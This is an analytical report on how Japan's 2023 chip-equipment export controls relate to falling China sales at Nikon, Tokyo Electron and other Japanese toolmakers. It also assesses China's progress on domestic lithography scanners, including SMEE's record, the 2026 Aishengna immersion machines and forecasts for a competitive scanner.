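Nikon mostly attributes its difficulties to its customers' spending. In the year to March 2025 it wrote down ¥7.9 billion of assets in its Precision Equipment Business, citing major customers' revised investment plans and the chip market's slow recovery. It also paid for job cuts at its American sales subsidiary. In November 2025 its president told investors that the business faced "business performance challenges at a major North American customer", according to Nikon's published script. The customer was probably Intel, historically the largest buyer of Nikon's scanners.

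In August 2025, investors asked whether trouble at some American makers of advanced chips had hurt Nikon's lithography business. Nikon (2025) replied that it had assumed limited scanner sales since the start of the financial year. Three months later it postponed all three immersion scanners planned for that year, according to its *Q&A of Financial Results for the 2nd Quarter* (2025). Nikon gave no reason, so a licensing delay is possible, but nothing in the company's account points to one.

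Sales of dry ArF scanners also fell, which export licensing cannot explain because these machines need no licence under the 2023 rules. Nikon's *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the Third Quarter* (2026) still forecast five sales for the year to March 2026, but the company sold three. It reported delays in installing some chip scanners.

Regional revenue is only a rough check on the American explanation. In Nikon's Precision Equipment Business, revenue from the United States rose from ¥20.9 billion to ¥25.9 billion in the year to March 2025. The next year it fell 24% to ¥19.6 billion, while revenue from China fell 7%. Nikon classifies revenue by location, and a large American chipmaker may take delivery at factories abroad, which could explain why the American figures look small for a dominant customer. Some of the fall in Europe could also reflect an American company's decisions.

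Nikon's emphasis was similar when it described its business risks in its 2025 results. The company warned that major customers might change their investment plans and that demand for immersion scanners might fall as competitors developed more advanced processes. It mentioned import and export regulations only in a general passage that also covered competition, labour and tax law.

Nikon made a net loss of ¥86.1 billion in the year to March 2026, mainly because of a ¥90.6 billion write-down in its metal 3D-printing business, so the loss is little evidence of the controls' effect. Its Precision Equipment business made an operating loss of ¥4.6 billion after ¥5.8 billion in write-downs that Nikon linked to the downturn in chip lithography.

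The Japanese business magazine FACTA called Nikon the only loser in a lithography industry that was profiting from artificial intelligence (*凋落「ニコン」が縮小均衡路線／新製品で「オーク製作所」を狙い撃ち*, 2026). It stressed that ASML had overtaken Nikon by monopolising extreme ultraviolet lithography, and that Canon was ahead in lithography for advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. Nikon was therefore badly placed for reasons that had little to do with Japan's export rules.

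The company expects to recover while those rules remain in force. In May 2026, Nikon (2026) reported strong demand for dry and immersion ArF scanners and more specific inquiries from several major chipmakers. It forecast sales of ten such machines in the year to March 2027, up from three. President Yasuhiro Omura said in July that a large part of the ¥360 billion Nikon planned to spend on growth by fiscal 2030 would go to chip lithography, according to Jiji Press' *Nikon to Focus Investment on Semiconductor Business* (2026).

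dpa-AFX's *Nikon Corporation H1 Profit Rises* (2026) reported that Nikon made a net profit of ¥10.7 billion in the six months to September 2026. Nikon had forecast a loss of ¥3 billion. The result covers the whole company, including cameras, so it does not show whether scanner sales met their forecast.

### The fall in the larger toolmakers' China sales

Nikon sold only 27 of the roughly 570 chip scanners bought worldwide in its latest financial year, so Tokyo Electron and its peers give a better picture of the industry. The newspaper Nikkei added up the China sales of five companies for the year to March 2026. Three make mainly front-end tools: Tokyo Electron, which sells deposition, etching and coating machines; Screen Holdings, which specialises in cleaning; and Kokusai Electric, which specialises in deposition. The other two make mainly back-end tools: Advantest makes chip testers, and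 Disco makes machines that cut and grind wafers.

The five companies' combined sales in China fell that year for the first time on record, to ¥1.47 trillion. Accounts of the Nikkei analysis differ on the size of the drop. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) gives 10%, while 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026) gives 12%. Both figures appear in 齐's *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (2026). They imply sales the year before of ¥1.63 trillion and ¥1.67 trillion respectively, a difference too small to affect the argument about causes.

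Combined China sales at the three front-end companies fell by nearly 20%, while Advantest's rose by about 20% and Disco's by nearly 10%. The group's total fell because the front-end companies had made roughly three quarters of its China sales the year before, judging by these rates.

China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also fell, from 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 34% in the first quarter of 2025 and 27% in the first quarter of 2026. Part of this fall came from higher sales to other customers, so it overstates any loss of Chinese business. Average monthly sales of Japanese-made chipmaking tools, including exports, reached a record ¥526 billion in the three months to May 2026, according to TechNews' *日本晶片設備銷售超旺 續破「5 千億」、刷新史高* (2026).

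Beijing's prediction also has limited support because, by 2026, Japanese toolmakers as a group were selling more than ever. Japan's customs figures show exports to China in July 2026 above their 2024 level, although those figures cover more companies and products than Nikkei's five.

### Why front-end sales fell

Weak demand does not explain the decline. Chinese buyers spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2025, compared with $49.6 billion in 2024, according to figures from the industry association SEMI that 芯智讯 reported. Exchange rates can account for very little of it, since the yen averaged ¥151 to the dollar in 2025 and ¥153 in 2024.

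The controls are consistent with the split between front-end and back-end tools, because the 2023 list consists of equipment for making circuits on the wafer and the masks used to print them. But the timing fits poorly, since sales kept rising after July 2023 and fell only in a financial year that began 20 months later. The timing of Japan's further controls fits better, because they came in May 2025, two months into that year, and they included annealing machines. But they also covered some chip-testing equipment, and Advantest, Japan's main supplier of testers, still increased its sales to China.

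An end to stockpiling fits the timing better. Chinese chipmakers had the most reason to buy front-end tools early, because governments had restricted those first, and they could cut back once they had enough. But China's total spending stayed flat, when it should have fallen unless chipmakers spent the money on something else, such as Chinese tools.

The Japanese research company MIR, whose data 齐 reported, estimated that Chinese toolmakers' share of front-end spending in China rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. They gained an average of nearly three percentage points a year, and three points of the whole Chinese market would be worth about $1.5 billion.

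A rough calculation suggests that this pace was too slow to explain the Japanese decline. The five companies lost ¥160–200 billion in China sales, or about $1.1–1.3 billion. They received roughly a quarter of Chinese spending on foreign tools, so they would have lost only about $0.4 billion if all foreign suppliers had lost sales in proportion to their shares. Competition could account for the whole fall only if Chinese toolmakers gained much faster in 2025 than in earlier years, or took sales mainly from Japanese companies. Either is possible, since MIR's figures cover only two dates and do not show the change in each year, and Chinese companies had made large gains in etching, one of Tokyo Electron's main lines.

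Back-end sales are another reason not to blame competition alone. Chinese toolmakers raised their share of that market even more, from 19% to 36%, yet Advantest and Disco still grew. Their part of the market may have expanded quickly enough for both Chinese and Japanese toolmakers to sell more. Screen saw opportunities in China because Chinese companies had begun to mass-produce high-performance chips, which need more testing.

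The end of stockpiling and competition from Chinese toolmakers are the most plausible causes of the weaker demand for foreign tools in 2025. Chipmakers that had bought many foreign tools in 2023 and 2024 needed fewer in 2025, and they spent more of their budgets on Chinese machines. Japan's controls probably had little direct effect. They may have contributed indirectly by giving buyers a reason to hurry their purchases and then to find suppliers at home, although the American controls gave them the same reason.

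Industry figures disagree about what comes next. Tokyo Electron's president, Toshiki Kawai, said the company kept its advantages in safety, environmental performance and productivity. Jun Okamoto, a consultant at the accounting firm KPMG, expected foreign companies to keep losing market share in China. A single year's fall is too little evidence to show who is right, especially since the customs figures for July 2026 show the opposite trend.

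### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, could affect both sales and servicing of Japanese tools in China. Nikon sold no immersion scanners anywhere in the year to March 2026, so a ban on selling them to China would mainly cost it future orders. A ban that also covered deposition, etching or cleaning tools would cost Japanese toolmakers much more, since Tokyo Electron still made more than a quarter of its sales in China in early 2026.

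In 2024, Washington was seeking limits from Japan on servicing, which would affect machines that Chinese factories have already bought. Toolmakers earn money from repairs and parts long after a sale, and higher service revenue helped Nikon's Precision Equipment Business beat its revenue forecast in the year to March 2026. Under such limits, Chinese chipmakers would lose the engineers who keep their Japanese tools running, giving them another reason to buy their next machines from Chinese suppliers.

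## Whether SMEE and other Chinese toolmakers can replace Japanese tools

By 2026 Chinese toolmakers were winning a growing share of China's spending on etching, cleaning and packaging equipment, where they compete with Japanese companies. They were much further behind in lithography. A state-owned company had started building immersion scanners, but nobody had shown that these machines could print chips in commercial volume.

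Qin Gang predicted in 2023 that restrictions would push China towards self-reliance. In June 2026 Chinese experts told Global Times that this was happening and that Japan's curbs were backfiring. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly said that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*), though ASML had an interest in saying so because it would lose sales under the bill. CSIS, however, argued in *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* that Chinese efforts in lithography had not meaningfully narrowed the gap and that China made its 7-nanometre chips on scanners bought from ASML.

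### Etching, cleaning and packaging

The localisation rate is the share of China's spending on chipmaking tools that goes to Chinese toolmakers. The table includes MIR's estimates for etching and cleaning, as 芯智讯 reported them, alongside its front-end and back-end figures.

| Type of tool | 2021 | 2025 | Main Japanese competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All front-end tools | 10% | 21% | Tokyo Electron, Screen, Kokusai Electric |
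| Etching | 10% | 37% | Tokyo Electron |
| Cleaning | 23% | 30% | Screen, Tokyo Electron |
| All back-end tools | 19% | 36% | Advantest, Disco |

AMEC and Naura account for much of the gain in etching. AMEC specialises in plasma etching, and by June 2026 it had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Naura makes both etching and deposition tools, so it competes with Tokyo Electron in two of the Japanese company's main businesses and with Kokusai in deposition. Naura rose from eighth among the world's toolmakers in 2022 to fifth in 2025, directly behind Tokyo Electron, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026).

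Chinese companies made slower progress in cleaning tools. ACM Shanghai leads them, but Screen still has about 38% of the market for machines that clean one wafer at a time.

Chinese machines often win orders without matching foreign ones. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a Chinese equipment executive said that most domestic tools still performed worse than the leading foreign products but that chipmakers had "no choice". The chipmakers SMIC and CXMT had both lost significant yield, the proportion of chips that work, because of domestic equipment, but they kept using it.

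Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the overall localisation rate at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, close to MIR's figures. Van Gerven's (2026) *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* reports a higher estimate from the China Semiconductor Industry Association of 35% for 2025, up ten percentage points from 2024.

The lower estimates are more plausible as measures of spending. In a Chinese market of about $49 billion, a 35% share would be about $17 billion, yet Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of about $4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The association's 18% for lithography, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, looks even harder to reconcile with sales. China bought €8.9 billion of equipment from ASML in 2024. With imports at that level, Chinese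 lithography companies would have to sell almost €2 billion a year to reach 18%, and none is known to come close. The association may be counting the number of machines, including cheap ones for packaging, rather than the amount spent on them.

Lithography also lowers MIR's front-end average. It accounted for nearly a quarter of the world's spending on chipmaking tools in 2024. If the proportion is similar in China and almost all of China's lithography spending goes to foreign suppliers, Chinese companies already have about 28% of the rest of the front-end market.

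The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA all increased their sales in China in early 2026, 芯智讯 reported, while the combined China sales of Japan's Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai fell in the year to March 2026. This is another reason to doubt that Chinese competition fully explains the Japanese decline, unless Chinese tools replace Japanese ones more easily than American ones.

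### SMEE's record

For two decades, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was China's main hope for a domestic scanner. It began in 2002 under the 863 Program, a state technology plan, to build a dry ArF machine. It fell well short, and the government renewed the effort in 2008. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, SMEE earned about $50 million from a KrF machine in the early 2010s, then dropped it for lack of interest. Only its i-line machines sold steadily, mostly for packaging.

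The SSA600, a dry ArF scanner for 90-nanometre chips, reached the prototype stage in 2011. The AI Futures Project found no evidence of commercial sales, although SMEE said in May 2025 that the machine was in mass production. A sale would not prove that the scanner worked well. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia of seeing an SMEE scanner that still did not work properly after a year in a customer's factory.

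The United States put SMEE on its Entity List in December 2022, which restricted the company's access to American parts and technology. Van Gerven's *Chinese chip gear maker readies 28nm-node immersion scanner* cites a 2023 Chinese newspaper report that SMEE would ship an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips by the end of that year. In December 2023 Zhangjiang Group, a state-backed shareholder, wrote on WeChat that SMEE "has successfully developed a 28nm lithography machine", but soon changed this to "is committed to developing advanced lithography machines". TrendForce's *Reports of SMEE Successfully Developing 28nm Lithography Machine* (2023) gives both versions and identifies the machine as the SSA/800-10W.

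The deletion may mean that the claim was false, premature or merely unwelcome. The semiconductor analyst Hutcheson wrote in *The Chip Insider* that the SSA800 would have trouble competing even if it worked. He estimated that SMEE would have to sell it for a small fraction of the price of an equivalent ASML scanner to match the ASML machine's cost of use.

In December 2025, China's science ministry awarded SMEE a contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a machine called the SSC800/10. The Chinese trade outlet ICSmart established that it was a KrF machine with a resolution of 110 nanometres, coarser than the SSA600's, according to TrendForce's *China’s SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025). Some people had assumed from the model number that it was the 28-nanometre scanner.

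In spring 2026 Chinese media reported that SMEE had put the SSA800 into mass production in January, shown it at a trade fair in March and reached yields of 90% to 95%. ICSmart rejected these reports on 10 May, according to Asia Times. A source at a Chinese chipmaker told ICSmart that the machine had not entered any commercial factory and appeared to still be in testing at a Shanghai research centre. ICSmart accepted a reported speed of 150 wafers an hour, though.

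ICSmart's account is more credible, as it fits a separate report, relayed by TrendForce in June, that the scanner was in verification. The yield claim is also doubtful, because yield depends on every step of chipmaking, and a scanner that has not run in a production line has no mass-production yield. SMEE has not confirmed any deliveries of the SSA800.

### Who makes the 2026 scanners

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion scanners. It cited two people familiar with the matter and did not name the company. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, then identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The Straits Times carried the Reuters story as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

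Some reports instead credit Shanghai Yuliangsheng Technology, a company founded in 2022 and affiliated with SiCarrier, a toolmaker with links to Huawei. SMIC began testing one of Yuliangsheng's immersion scanners in September 2025. All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* names both companies and attributes the underlying technology to Yuliangsheng.

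The two accounts are compatible. Reuters' source said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and corporate and recruitment records list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address. Asia Times, citing Chinese analysts, reported that SMEE had moved its immersion engineers and technology to Yuliangsheng in 2025, and that the combined team now worked inside Aishengna on a version of the SSA800. Most likely, Yuliangsheng and SMEE developed the scanner and Aishengna is producing it. If so, the SSA800 and the "new" machine of July 2026 are largely the same project rather than two breakthroughs.

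Aishengna has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital from two state-owned shareholders, but no website. Neither it nor its shareholders answered Reuters' questions.

The plan is to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML ships about 130 immersion scanners a year, so five would equal about 4% of its output and 20 about 15%. If ASML raises its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, as it intends, 20 would equal about 12%. ASML's best immersion scanners are also faster, processing 330 wafers an hour, more than twice the rate reported for the SSA800.

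Nikon is a much smaller rival than ASML and expects to sell only three immersion scanners in the year to March 2027. If Aishengna meets its plan, China will build more of these machines than Japan, though they would mostly replace purchases from ASML.

### From delivery to volume production

Reports of "mass production" in July 2026 referred to building scanners, about one every ten weeks, not to using them to mass-produce chips.

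A company can announce a scanner when it has only a prototype. A delivered machine is in the customer's building, but possibly only for trials. At acceptance, the maker and the customer check that the machine meets the agreed specification. Acceptance can come before or after delivery. AMIES, a company that SMEE spun off in 2025 to sell its packaging machines, completed acceptance of a 350-nanometre stepper at its own factory before shipping it, according to SMM's *The First 350nm Stepper Lithography Machine from Core Micro Assembly Officially Shipped* (2025).

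Volume production is much harder. Analysts at JP Morgan wrote that it depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Overlay is how precisely the scanner aligns each new layer of the circuit with the layers beneath it. Small errors matter most when a chipmaker exposes one layer several times to print finer patterns, as SMIC does for 7-nanometre chips. Toolmakers correct such errors by working with chipmakers on real wafers, so the first machines in a factory serve partly to collect data.

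It is unclear whether Aishengna has completed its first deliveries. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered five systems. A day earlier, Reuters reported that deliveries were expected during 2026. Both reports say the machines need more testing, and no customer has reported accepting one or using it to make chips for sale.

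### Parts and materials from Japan

Most components of the new scanners are Chinese, but some critical parts come from Japan, according to *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, Tom's Hardware's summary of a report by The Information. Delays at Chinese suppliers held back output in 2026. No public account identifies the Japanese parts or their makers.

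Asia Times reports that Chinese media put the domestic share of the SSA800's components at about 70%, but that its makers still had to import the light source, some lenses and mirrors, and the software that synchronises the moving parts, or find them second-hand. A scanner needs all of these to run, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to how well production would survive a ban.

Chipmakers also need Japanese products to use a finished scanner. The coater track, which applies and develops the resist, works as a single unit with the scanner. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for coater tracks in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Its Chinese competitor Kingsemi has a track for 28-nanometre chips. Resist is a greater weakness for China. Four Japanese companies supply 72.5% of the ArF type, and Chinese companies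 make less than 1% of the resist for immersion lithography.

Chinese scanners could therefore increase demand for some Japanese goods. Japan's 2023 list covers resist-coating tools only for extreme ultraviolet lithography, so the coating tools used with immersion scanners, known as tracks, fall outside that item. But Japan has added to the list before. If it restricted resist, tracks or scanner parts, it could slow China's lithography programme more than it has by requiring export licences for Nikon's few immersion machines.

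### When China might have a competitive scanner

In June 2026, before the news about Aishengna, the AI Futures Project forecast that a Chinese immersion scanner capable of 7-nanometre production would enter large-scale commercial use in about 2035. It used ASML's history as a guide and made two sets of estimates.

For the first set, it measured how long the whole industry took to reach commercial 7-nanometre production, which TSMC began in 2018. That was 30 years after Nikon delivered the first KrF machine for research and 27 years after ASML shipped its first commercial one. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032, and adding 27 years to SMEE's first KrF machine in 2011 gives 2038.

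For the second set, it judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was comparable to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML needed eight more years to build a scanner suited to 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC took three years after that to begin production. At the same pace, Yuliangsheng would have such a scanner in 2033 and production would begin in 2036.

These dates are a starting point based on one company's experience. China could move faster because it knows which designs succeeded, can take apart imported machines and has hired former ASML engineers. It could also move more slowly because its parts suppliers are weaker and its chipmakers prefer ASML's scanners when they can get them. The estimates also depend heavily on the starting dates chosen, since SMEE abandoned the KrF machine on which the 2038 figure is based.

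The July reports undermined the forecast less than ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) suggested. The forecast concerned 7-nanometre production at scale, while Aishengna is starting with a handful of machines for 28-nanometre chips. The AI Futures Project had also already taken account of reports that Yuliangsheng aimed for mass production as early as 2027. The July news makes that plan more believable but gives little indication of how long the next steps will take.

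In September the bank UBS predicted that China would produce immersion systems in high volume within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). This too is an easier target than 7-nanometre production, so both forecasts could be right. UBS also compared China's present capabilities to ASML's in around 2004, an earlier stage than the AI Futures Project had assumed. Applying that project's second method to the UBS comparison would move its dates later, to 2037–2040.

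### What Japan's rules contributed

China was trying to build its own chipmaking tools long before 2023. The state programmes behind SMEE date from 2002 and 2008. SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng existed before Japan announced its controls, and the main American restrictions were in place by then. Nikkei Asia's sources credited the American controls with creating a "golden era" for Chinese toolmakers. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, a month after Japan's rules took effect, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the rules prompted its founding, especially since its scanner competes mainly with Dutch machines.

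The increases in MIR's figures also don't correspond to Japan's list. The 2023 controls cover no back-end tools, yet the localisation rate for those tools rose by 17 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, compared with 11 points for front-end tools. Etching and cleaning each have three items on the list, but the rate rose by 27 points in etching and only seven in cleaning. Other factors must explain much of this pattern, likely including government support, American restrictions and the quality of the available Chinese machines.

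It is still reasonable to think that Japan's rules made some difference. Chinese chipmakers that had turned to Japan after the American controls of 2022 now had reason to doubt Japanese supplies too, and to test domestic tools, including types that Japan had not restricted. Comparing listed and unlisted tools would miss this effect, and MIR's figures cover only two years, so they cannot show whether localisation sped up after July 2023.

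The import surge in 2023 and 2024 probably took some orders from Chinese toolmakers, since money spent on a Japanese etching tool could not be spent on one from AMEC or Naura. But it also helped them, because the imported machines equipped new factories that needed other tools as well. A Naura engineer told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers shared the settings and data from their foreign machines with Chinese suppliers to help them improve their tools, and industry executives said that companies bought some foreign tools just to study their parts.

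More recently, Beijing has ordered chipmakers to buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, TrendForce reported, and the target for mature chips is about 70% by 2027. Such a rule would reduce Japanese sales even if Tokyo lifted its controls, but it cannot by itself produce a reliable scanner. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder and the heads of Naura and the memory-chip maker YMTC co-wrote an article calling the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".
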